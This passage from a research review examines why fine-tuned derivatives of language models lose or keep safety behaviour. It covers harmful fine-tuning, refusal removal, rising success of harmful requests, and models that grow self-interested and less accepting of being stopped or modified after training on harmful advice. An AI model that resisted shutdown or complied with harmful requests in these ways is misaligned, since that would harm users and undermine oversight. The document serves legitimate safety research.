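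The table compares SafeLM with versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. It shows the average success rate of harmful requests on four tests and average accuracy on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Harmful requests before mathematics training (%) | After (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with safety post-training | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
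| SmolLM2 with safety post-training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| Student of a safety-post-trained teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| Student of SafeLM, trained on the teacher's text | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| Student of SafeLM, trained on its own text | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

All four versions of SmolLM2 had the same pretraining, so the amount of pretraining can't explain why the success rate rose by 5 points in one and by 12 to 15 points in the others. The student needed SafeLM to correct the student's own mistakes. Distillation from an ordinary safe model didn't help the control students, and neither did training on text that SafeLM had written.

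SafeLM's own result may partly reflect its limited ability. It scored 26.6 percent on a general knowledge test where guessing would score 25 percent, and a model that knows so little may fail to give a harmful answer that counts as a success. This concern doesn't apply to the best student, which was as capable as the ordinary SmolLM2, or to Maini and colleagues' comparison, in which the safety-pretrained and ordinary models had similar abilities.

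The robustness also transferred to larger models from another family, although less completely. After mathematics training, harmful requests succeeded 11.6 percent of the time on a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, compared with 18.7 percent on the same model with ordinary safety training. The rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama were 11.9 and 16.7 percent.

Distillation gave limited protection against harmful fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe answers and tested the models on a separate set of harmful questions. When a tenth of the data was unsafe, the SmolLM2 student gave harmful answers 51.0 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for the ordinary safety-trained model. When a fifth or more was unsafe, the two gave harmful answers about equally often. SafeLM gave harmful answers 23.2 percent of the time when a fifth of the data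 was unsafe and 40.8 percent when two fifths was. Pretraining may therefore provide some protection that distillation does not, though SafeLM's limited ability makes the size of this advantage uncertain.

Distillation may work because it changes how a model continues plain text as well as how it replies as an assistant. Shang and colleagues looked at places in plain text where the SmolLM2 base model continued a harmful prompt with a harmful word. Ordinary safety training barely changed the probability of those words, while on-policy distillation from SafeLM reduced it almost as much as safety pretraining had. Ordinary post-training may teach a model how an assistant replies but leave its other writing habits intact, and later fine-tuning could then bring those habits into the assistant's replies.

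A defender of the return view could plausibly say that distillation changes the prior itself, so the student returns to a better one. But they would then have to give up the claim that a prior is hard to change because of the amount of data behind it. Ji and colleagues rely on that claim to explain why rebound should grow with pretraining.

### The order of the same data

Ji and colleagues' theorem treats all the data as one pool, so moving a document from early to late in training should make no difference. *Alignment Pretraining* gives one reason to doubt this, because putting the documents about AI behaving badly at the end raised the base model's misalignment score far more than spreading them throughout, even though it used only about an eleventh as many tokens.

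Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested the order of training data more carefully. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind, such as web text, mathematics or, for the safety copy, discussions of harmful requests. After identical supervised training, the web and safety copies differed by only about one point on refusals, ability and following instructions, and the safety copy did not refuse more often.

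The researchers then gave all the copies the same preference training for general helpfulness. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web copy and by 24.0 points in the safety copy. Text about norms and model governance also concerned alignment, but it gave little or no protection. When Lu and colleagues trained two copies on the same web and safety text in opposite orders, the protection depended on the safety text coming last.

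The protection almost disappeared when the last batch was only a few hundredths of a percent of the size of earlier training. A batch of 500 million tokens is about 1 percent of 49 billion but only 0.0125 percent of 4 trillion, so a commercial developer would need far more text than Lu and colleagues used. These results suggest that both the proportion of safety text and its position in training affect how well refusals survive.

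*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, July 2026) kept the total amount of bad data constant and changed only its timing. The researchers trained small networks on invented sentences about people, governed by rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". Sentences that broke a rule counted as misaligned. In the balanced curriculum, 40 percent of the sentences broke a rule throughout pretraining. In the imbalanced one, the share rose steadily from 5 to 80 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks from both curricula on correct sentences only.

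In free writing, both groups almost stopped breaking the rules. But when a prompt directly tested a rule, the networks from the balanced curriculum still gave misaligned answers a higher probability than the other group did. The two groups had been about equal on these prompts before fine-tuning. If only dataset size mattered, they would not have differed afterward. The most recent pretraining data can't explain the result either, because the networks that did better had seen mostly bad sentences at the end of pretraining.

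Bruijns and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks organise what they learn. After the imbalanced curriculum, following a rule depended more on one early layer, where the network attended to the earlier word that triggered the rule. In a separate task, networks learned to copy either the first or the last item of a string. Those that learned the two skills at different times used partly separate circuits, so training them to refuse one task had little effect on the other. Networks that learned both skills together used the same circuit, and often refused both tasks after the same training.

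The two studies measured different outcomes, so their seemingly opposite recommendations, to put good data last in one and first in the other, don't necessarily conflict. Lu and colleagues measured how much safety a model loses in later training, while Bruijns and colleagues measured how thoroughly alignment training removes bad behaviour. The small networks were not fine-tuned further after alignment training, so the results can't show whether the remaining misalignment would increase again.

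### What elasticity and persona selection predict

Both views imply that better pretraining should help when the fine-tuning data is harmless. On the elasticity view, the model returns to a safer base. On the selection view, pretraining has made the better characters more probable, and training on mathematics problems does little to shift the model towards a worse one. SafeLM's robustness is therefore not evidence for one view over the other.

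Their predictions differ when the new data strongly suggests a bad character, because a better prior helps a great deal against forgetting but can do little against strong evidence. In the three-character example, suppose better pretraining cuts the malicious character's prior from 5 to 1 percent and raises the ordinary writer's by the same amount. If the model only forgets its post-training, the malicious character's final share falls from 2.5 to 0.5 percent. If it also receives the new evidence, the share falls only from 97 to 88 percent.

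In *Alignment Pretraining*, models pretrained on documents about AIs behaving well kept their advantage through harmless fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on harmful advice still misaligned them.

Another result from the same study fits the selection view's idea that pretraining sets separate priors for separate characters. The researchers wrote stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special token, and added them to a model's pretraining data. When told that it was this being, the model chose fewer misaligned actions than a model with ordinary pretraining did. But the researchers also removed documents about AI from the data, which may explain some of the improvement.

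The distillation results are a problem for an argument based on data volume, but the selection view didn't predict them either. It gives no obvious reason why a student would learn a more durable character from corrections to its own text than from reading its teacher's text.

The strict forms of both views ignore the order of the data, so the effects of order are a problem for them. To fit these experiments, either view would have to describe how early training changes what a network learns from later examples.

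## Which way ordinary fine-tuning moves derivatives

Much of the evidence on drift comes from experiments that fine-tune models on deliberately harmful data, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. Most developers fine-tune on harmless data, so a theory of drift has to predict what happens there too. The table shows what the three views predict for harmless data and what researchers have found.

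| Trait | Return | Selection | New values | Evidence after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Falls toward the base model's rate, whatever the data | Falls if the examples suggest someone who helps with anything | No fixed direction | Often falls, sometimes rises |
| Flattery | Moves toward the base model's level | Rises only if the training answers flatter | No fixed direction | Rose after long training on ordinary instructions |
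| Political and moral opinions | Spread out, as in pretraining text | Shift toward those of the examples' likely author | May match neither earlier model | GPT-4o's extreme moral ratings rose from 19% to 48% after secure code |
| Hostility | Rises at most to the base model's level | Stays low | Could rise past both earlier models | Stays rare: 0.2% misaligned answers in GPT-4o after secure code |
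| Variety of personas | The base model's wide range comes back | Narrows toward one character | Characters become less stable or distinct | Consistency within a character fell by 60% after secure code |

Only the first row has much evidence behind it. The flattery result comes from Nghiem and colleagues, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes it. The result fits a return to the pretraining prior only if the base model flatters more than the assistant does. The last three rows use control models from studies of insecure code, and those studies did not test GPT-4o's base model.

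### Refusals after 100 ordinary examples

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues showed how little data this takes in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes. Some copies first received extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then sent each model harmful requests and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 percent.

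| Starting model | Harmful requests that succeed: before (%) | After 100 examples, all weights (%) | After 100, LoRA (%) | After 5,000, LoRA (%) | MMLU: before (%) | MMLU: after 100, all weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
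| Qwen | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 73.7 | 68.7 |

Training all the weights made most harmful requests succeed in every model. Llama's general knowledge score also fell by about 14 points, so damage to the model may explain part of its change. Damage is a poor explanation for Qwen, whose knowledge score fell by less than 5 points while its success rate for harmful requests rose by 56 points. Training with LoRA on 100 examples did far less harm, and the two ordinary assistants became slightly safer.

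Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of safety on a minority of training examples whose gradients conflict with it. Guo and colleagues therefore used two ranking methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least. After the ordinary Llama assistant was trained on these examples, harmful requests still succeeded 53 or 67 percent of the time, depending on the ranking method, compared with 76 percent after training on random examples. In one of six comparisons, the low-conflict examples damaged safety more than random ones.

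This fits the return view, which doesn't require the data to have any special content. But all 100 examples show someone making a request and getting an answer. A model could learn from them to answer every request without becoming more like its base model in any other way.

In the Llama copy trained on 256 extra safety examples, fine-tuning damaged safety behavior from earlier post-training as well as from the latest training. If it had undone only the latest training, the copy should have returned to the ordinary assistant's 6.2 percent, but it went to 85.7 percent. The base model's score on the same test is unknown.

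Guo and colleagues think that safety training mostly connects a model's recognition of a harmful request to a refusal at the output, and that fine-tuning disturbs this connection. In the damaged Llama model, signals for refusing still grew through the layers, but signals for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the success rate of harmful requests back to zero. Beginning the model's answer with an apology cut the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent without further training.

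These results suggest the model still has what it needs to refuse. They don't rule out a return to pretraining priors, because a base model would probably also continue an apology with a refusal. In another test, the researchers copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one and restored 97 percent of its preference for refusing. This was almost guaranteed, since a model computes its next word directly from those activations.

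### How single examples move a model

Some harmless fine-tuning examples damage a model's safety much more than others. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how each example moves a model's weights. They made two copies of an assistant, training one on harmful answers and giving the other more safety training. The change in weights from the original assistant to the first copy defined a danger direction, and the change to the second defined a safety direction.

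They then trained the original assistant on ordinary instructions and tracked its weights. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 examples from Dolly, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. The safety score fell from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then dropped below 1. The weights moved in the same pattern in all six combinations of three models and two datasets.

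The danger direction probably reflects more than learning to give harmful answers. The harmful copy also learned to answer every request in the style of its training set, and ordinary instruction data teaches something similar. A third copy, trained on harmless answers to comparable requests, would show how much of the direction comes from fine-tuning in general. The study also doesn't measure a return to pretraining priors, because both directions start from the assistant and neither leads to its base model.

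The score for a single example has a simple interpretation. Let g be the gradient of the example's loss, L(start) the loss in the starting model, and V the arrow in weight space from the starting model to a reference model. A training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg. For small distances, the loss in the reference model is about L(start) + g·V, which gives

(−ηg)·V ≈ η [L(start) − L(reference)]

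A training step therefore moves the model toward the reference model if the reference model assigns the training answer a higher probability than the starting model does. Wang and colleagues normalize the step within each part of the network, project it onto the safety and danger directions, and subtract the safety projection from the danger projection.

The scores predict damage well. The team ranked Dolly's examples and trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking. Harmful requests succeeded 71.3, 29.5, 10.2, 7.3 and 2.6 percent of the time, from the riskiest set to the safest. The rate fell at every step in 10 of 12 settings. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B also ranked the sets correctly for Llama-3.1-8B, although harmful requests still succeeded 28 percent of the time when Llama was trained on the safest set. The return view allows some data to move a model further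 than other data, so this spread is consistent with that view.

The same formula suggests a possible mechanism for the return view if the base model replaces the harmful copy. A training step would then move the assistant toward the base model whenever the base model assigns the answer a higher probability than the assistant does. In Giordani's measurements, this condition held for Alpaca's answers. Training on ordinary answers could move an assistant toward its base model simply because the answers are not in the assistant's own style.

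This argument doesn't depend on the size of the pretraining data. It also implies that training on answers the assistant wrote itself should cause little return to the pretraining priors, which can be tested. But the approximation is rough over a distance as large as that between a base model and an assistant, and it doesn't give the size of the push. The push might also change only the model's style.

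### Harmless training that seems to make models safer

Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce refusals. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (June 2026) trained four assistants with LoRA on tasks that have checkable answers. They picked the version of each model that did best on its task, as a developer would, and gave it 1,840 harmful prompts. Another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each answer was harmful.

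| Fine-tuning task | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The rate of harmful answers rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in 5. The two largest rises, in the Qwen models after multiple-choice training, reflect a lost ability to hold a conversation rather than a loss of safety. These models had learned to reply with a single letter and often answered dangerous requests that way. Llama Guard labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

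The mathematics and science-reasoning tasks, which call for longer answers, cause fewer such problems. With these tasks, the rate of harmful answers rose by less than 2 points in each of four cases and fell in the other four. The largest drop was in Qwen3-4B, from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. A return to pretraining priors could explain that drop only if the base model gave fewer harmful answers than the finished assistant, which would be surprising.

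The timing also fits poorly with the return view. Models generally became less safe during the first one or two passes through the data and safer again during later ones, though the data contained no safety examples. A steady pull toward pretraining should have kept moving them away from the assistant's behavior. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the cause of this recovery is not yet clear.

The choice of test can reverse the result. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of BeaverTails prompts. The choice of judge also matters. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca, one judge scored it as complying with more requests after the fifth pass than after the first, while Llama Guard classified fewer of its answers as harmful. These results are compatible because a model can agree to help and then write something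 useless or innocuous.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of a model's answers, which measures how predictable another language model finds the text. High perplexity can mean the answers are gibberish, and researchers who don't check for this can mistake a broken model for a dangerous one.

### Why refusal is weak evidence

A model may refuse less often because it is returning to its base model's behavior, because fine-tuning has damaged it generally, or because the training examples taught it to answer every request. Other measurements can help separate these causes. General damage should also lower scores on ability tests, so it is an unlikely explanation for the ordinary Llama assistant's results. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, harmful requests to that model succeeded 45 percent of the time, but its MMLU score had dropped by only 3 points.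 A return to the base model should bring back its other habits, such as continuing the user's question instead of answering it. Learned compliance should leave most other traits unchanged, and mixing refusals of harmful requests into the training data should largely prevent it.

Base models also sometimes refuse, since web text contains refusals by people and, in recent years, by chatbots. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026), Han and Takahashi gave the same test to the pretrained-only Llama-3.2-1B and its post-trained version. The base model scored 38 out of 100 for resisting harmful requests, and the post-trained version scored 56. Both received an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have raised the base model's score. A derivative that refused nothing would score far below its base model on such a test, so fine-tuning would have done more than return it to the base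 model's behavior.

### Public derivatives of Llama and Qwen

Han and Takahashi mainly wanted to know how published derivatives behave. They tested seven derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B on 15 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover resistance to harmful requests and to requests for help with cyberattacks, acceptance of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and general ability.

The study includes a pretrained-only model for Llama but not for Qwen. It doesn't compute return shares, but its Llama scores are enough to calculate them. The table gives each model's change in points from the starting model, along with the return share and residual over all four measures.

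| Llama-3.2-1B model | Resists harmful requests | Resists cyber misuse | Accepts harmless requests | General ability | Return share | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (content safety) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 | 0.85 | 4.0 |
| code-instruct (programming) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 | 0.20 | 16.1 |
| APIGen-FC (calling software tools) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 | 0.18 | 6.9 |
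| Instruct-v2-FC (calling software tools) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 | 0.06 | 13.8 |
| Abliterated (refusals removed) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 | 0.02 | 3.3 |
| CyberXP (assessing cyber threats) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 | −0.21 | 19.9 |
| Vikhr (general instructions) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 | −0.26 | 9.4 |

The makers of the first derivative and the programming model probably fine-tuned the base model directly, so neither model had any of the assistant's post-training to lose. This would explain why the first derivative seems to have returned almost perfectly to its pretraining priors. In the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, both models' weights differ from the assistant's by 18.3 percent, exactly as much as the base model's do. The other five derivatives differ by only 0.9 to 3.8 percent.

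The other five derivatives don't consistently lie between the assistant and the base model, and their return shares average −0.04. Three moved much farther off the line between those two models than along it. The other two moved slightly farther along the line than off it, but APIGen-FC moved toward the base model and Vikhr moved away from it. Four of the five became better at resisting cyber misuse, where the base model is weakest.

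All five models that probably started from the assistant lost general ability, which makes them look more like the base model because it also scores low on ability. Without the ability measure, the average return share falls to about −0.1. The study's own averages suggest more erosion because they count the base model as a derivative. In those averages, the Llama group lost 4.9 points of resistance to harmful requests and 4.8 points of resistance to cyber misuse. The five models alone lost 0.9 points of resistance to harmful requests and gained 5.6 points of resistance to cyber misuse.

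These figures are very noisy, however. Three language models judged each answer, and all three agreed on only 22 percent of almost 276,000 answers checked from versions of the models with a safety patch. Three judges choosing between two labels at random would all agree 25 percent of the time. An outside judge agreed with the majority on 79 percent of answers to one set of harmful requests but only 53 percent of answers to a set about cyberattacks. The cyber scores dominate the return shares because they account for 70 percent of the squared distance between the assistant and the base model. On resistance to harmful requests alone, the five return shares range from −0.35 to 0.32.

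The tests also failed to detect that the Abliterated model's maker had deliberately removed its refusals. This change should have been obvious, but the model's score on harmful requests fell by only 1.9 points. Among four derivatives of the larger Llama-3.1-8B, one called "Uncensored" scored 3.8 points safer than its starting model. The tests could therefore miss a real return of refusals.

The sample is not typical of public derivatives either. Han and Takahashi began with 2,688 derivatives from four model families, kept those with good documentation, and hand-picked a varied selection from two families. The selection included models that their makers had intentionally made less safe.

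In the Qwen group, by contrast, all four derivatives refused more harmless requests than their starting model, by 20 points on average. One that had been trained to call software tools became 18 points better at resisting harmful requests and accepted 30 points fewer harmless ones. Another serves as a safety filter, and the judges may have mistaken its verdicts for refusals. The return share can't be calculated for this group without scores for Qwen's base model, but we wouldn't expect a return to make models refuse more of everything.

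### An instrument for measuring drift

In a paper from October 2026, Kaplan set out to measure drift with known precision. His test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more access or resources than a task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A language model classifies the answers, and every model answers everything twice, which shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

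The two rounds typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The smallest change the instrument can reliably detect on that trait is 3 to 11 points, depending on the model, compared with 11 to 23 points for refusals. Many reports of drift compare rates that are much closer together, such as 0.4 and 0.9 percent. Kaplan calculates that telling those two apart would take about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

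He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,000 medical questions. He trained one version of each model on only correct answers, another on only subtly harmful answers, and others on a mixture of the two. All versions of a model had the same questions, number of examples and training settings. Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, so he tested it with reasoning on and off.

| Model | Correct advice: change in refusals (points) | Correct advice: change in aligned self-interest answers (points) | Further change in self-interest answers with harmful advice (points) |
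|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | −9 | +1 | −12 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −31 | +5 | −43 |
| Llama | −19 | −2 | −31 |

Fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered refusals but left self-interest roughly unchanged. This is the clearest sign that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals without a broad change of character, and learned compliance explains it well. A return to pretraining priors could also explain it if the base models are no more self-interested than the assistants, but Kaplan did not test the base models. The evidence on refusals is also thin. Kaplan had not planned this comparison, the change in Qwen with reasoning on was within the noise, and the change in Llama was close to the smallest that 35 questions can detect. A second judge, which rated answers from 1 to 7, also found that Llama's answers about self-interest got slightly worse.

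The gap between correct and harmful advice is much harder to explain as a pure return to pretraining priors. The two versions had equal amounts of training, so a general loss of post-training should have affected them about equally. But with reasoning off, Qwen's self-interest answers worsened by 5 points when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 when half was, 30 when three quarters was, and 43 when all of it was. The selection view predicts this kind of dependence on content.

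Another result is hard to reconcile with strict selection. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the conversation before each question, written as if the unmodified Qwen had given the answers. If examples act as evidence about who is speaking, these exchanges should have had some effect, but the model's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score after 100 correct exchanges. However, he ran this test only with reasoning on, which makes drift harder to detect. With reasoning off, the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice was 30 points less aligned than the correct-advice version, but with reasoning on the gap was only 1 point.

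That effect complicates measuring return shares. A pretrained-only model has no separate reasoning mode, so a tester has to choose which of the assistant's modes to compare it with. A derivative might seem to have stayed close to the starting model in one mode and moved far from it in the other.

A model's activations can shift along a direction associated with a trait for reasons unrelated to that trait. Kaplan found that movement along a direction associated with power-seeking grew with the share of harmful advice in the training data. But training Qwen on correct advice alone also moved it along that direction, without making its behavior less aligned, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful advice. Giordani's projection onto the post-training direction may have the same weakness, because it had no control trained on harmless data.

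Kaplan nevertheless adopts the erosion view, in a single sentence that cites Giordani and adds no argument. His experiments don't test that view, and the strong effect of harmful content suggests that erosion is at most a partial explanation. He comes closer to the erosion view in one of his proposed explanations for the effect of reasoning, which is that deliberation may let the original safety training influence the answer again. He also suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no written reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly.

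### Following values through every stage

A better test would score the same values in the base model, the starting model and several derivatives trained on different harmless data. The experiment with harmless data in *Alignment Pretraining* came close, but its fine-tuning data may have been too familiar to the models to cause much drift. Zhang and colleagues also compared models at all three stages, but they fine-tuned on data chosen to cause misalignment.

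Model families with published pretraining checkpoints, such as OLMo, would suit this test. Researchers could see when a trait appeared, how far post-training moved it and whether later training moved it back. They would need questions on flattery, politics and morality as well as refusals, in a format a base model can answer. They should also include derivatives trained on the assistant's own answers, to see how much of any return is only a change of style.

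The return share would be hard to measure precisely. Kaplan's 30 self-interest questions can detect a difference of about 8 points between two Llama derivatives, which corresponds to a 95 percent margin of error of about 6 points. If the base model and the assistant differed by 20 points on that trait, the return share would have a margin of about 0.3 either way, even if the base model were measured perfectly. Reducing this to 0.1 would take roughly 250 questions.

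Chance error in the starting model's score can also bias the return share upward, because both arrows begin at that score. If the score is too high, both the derivative and the base model appear lower by comparison, which looks like a return. The calculation for the public Llama derivatives has this flaw, yet their average return share is still close to zero. Testing the starting model twice, as Kaplan does, would remove the bias by giving each arrow a separate measurement.
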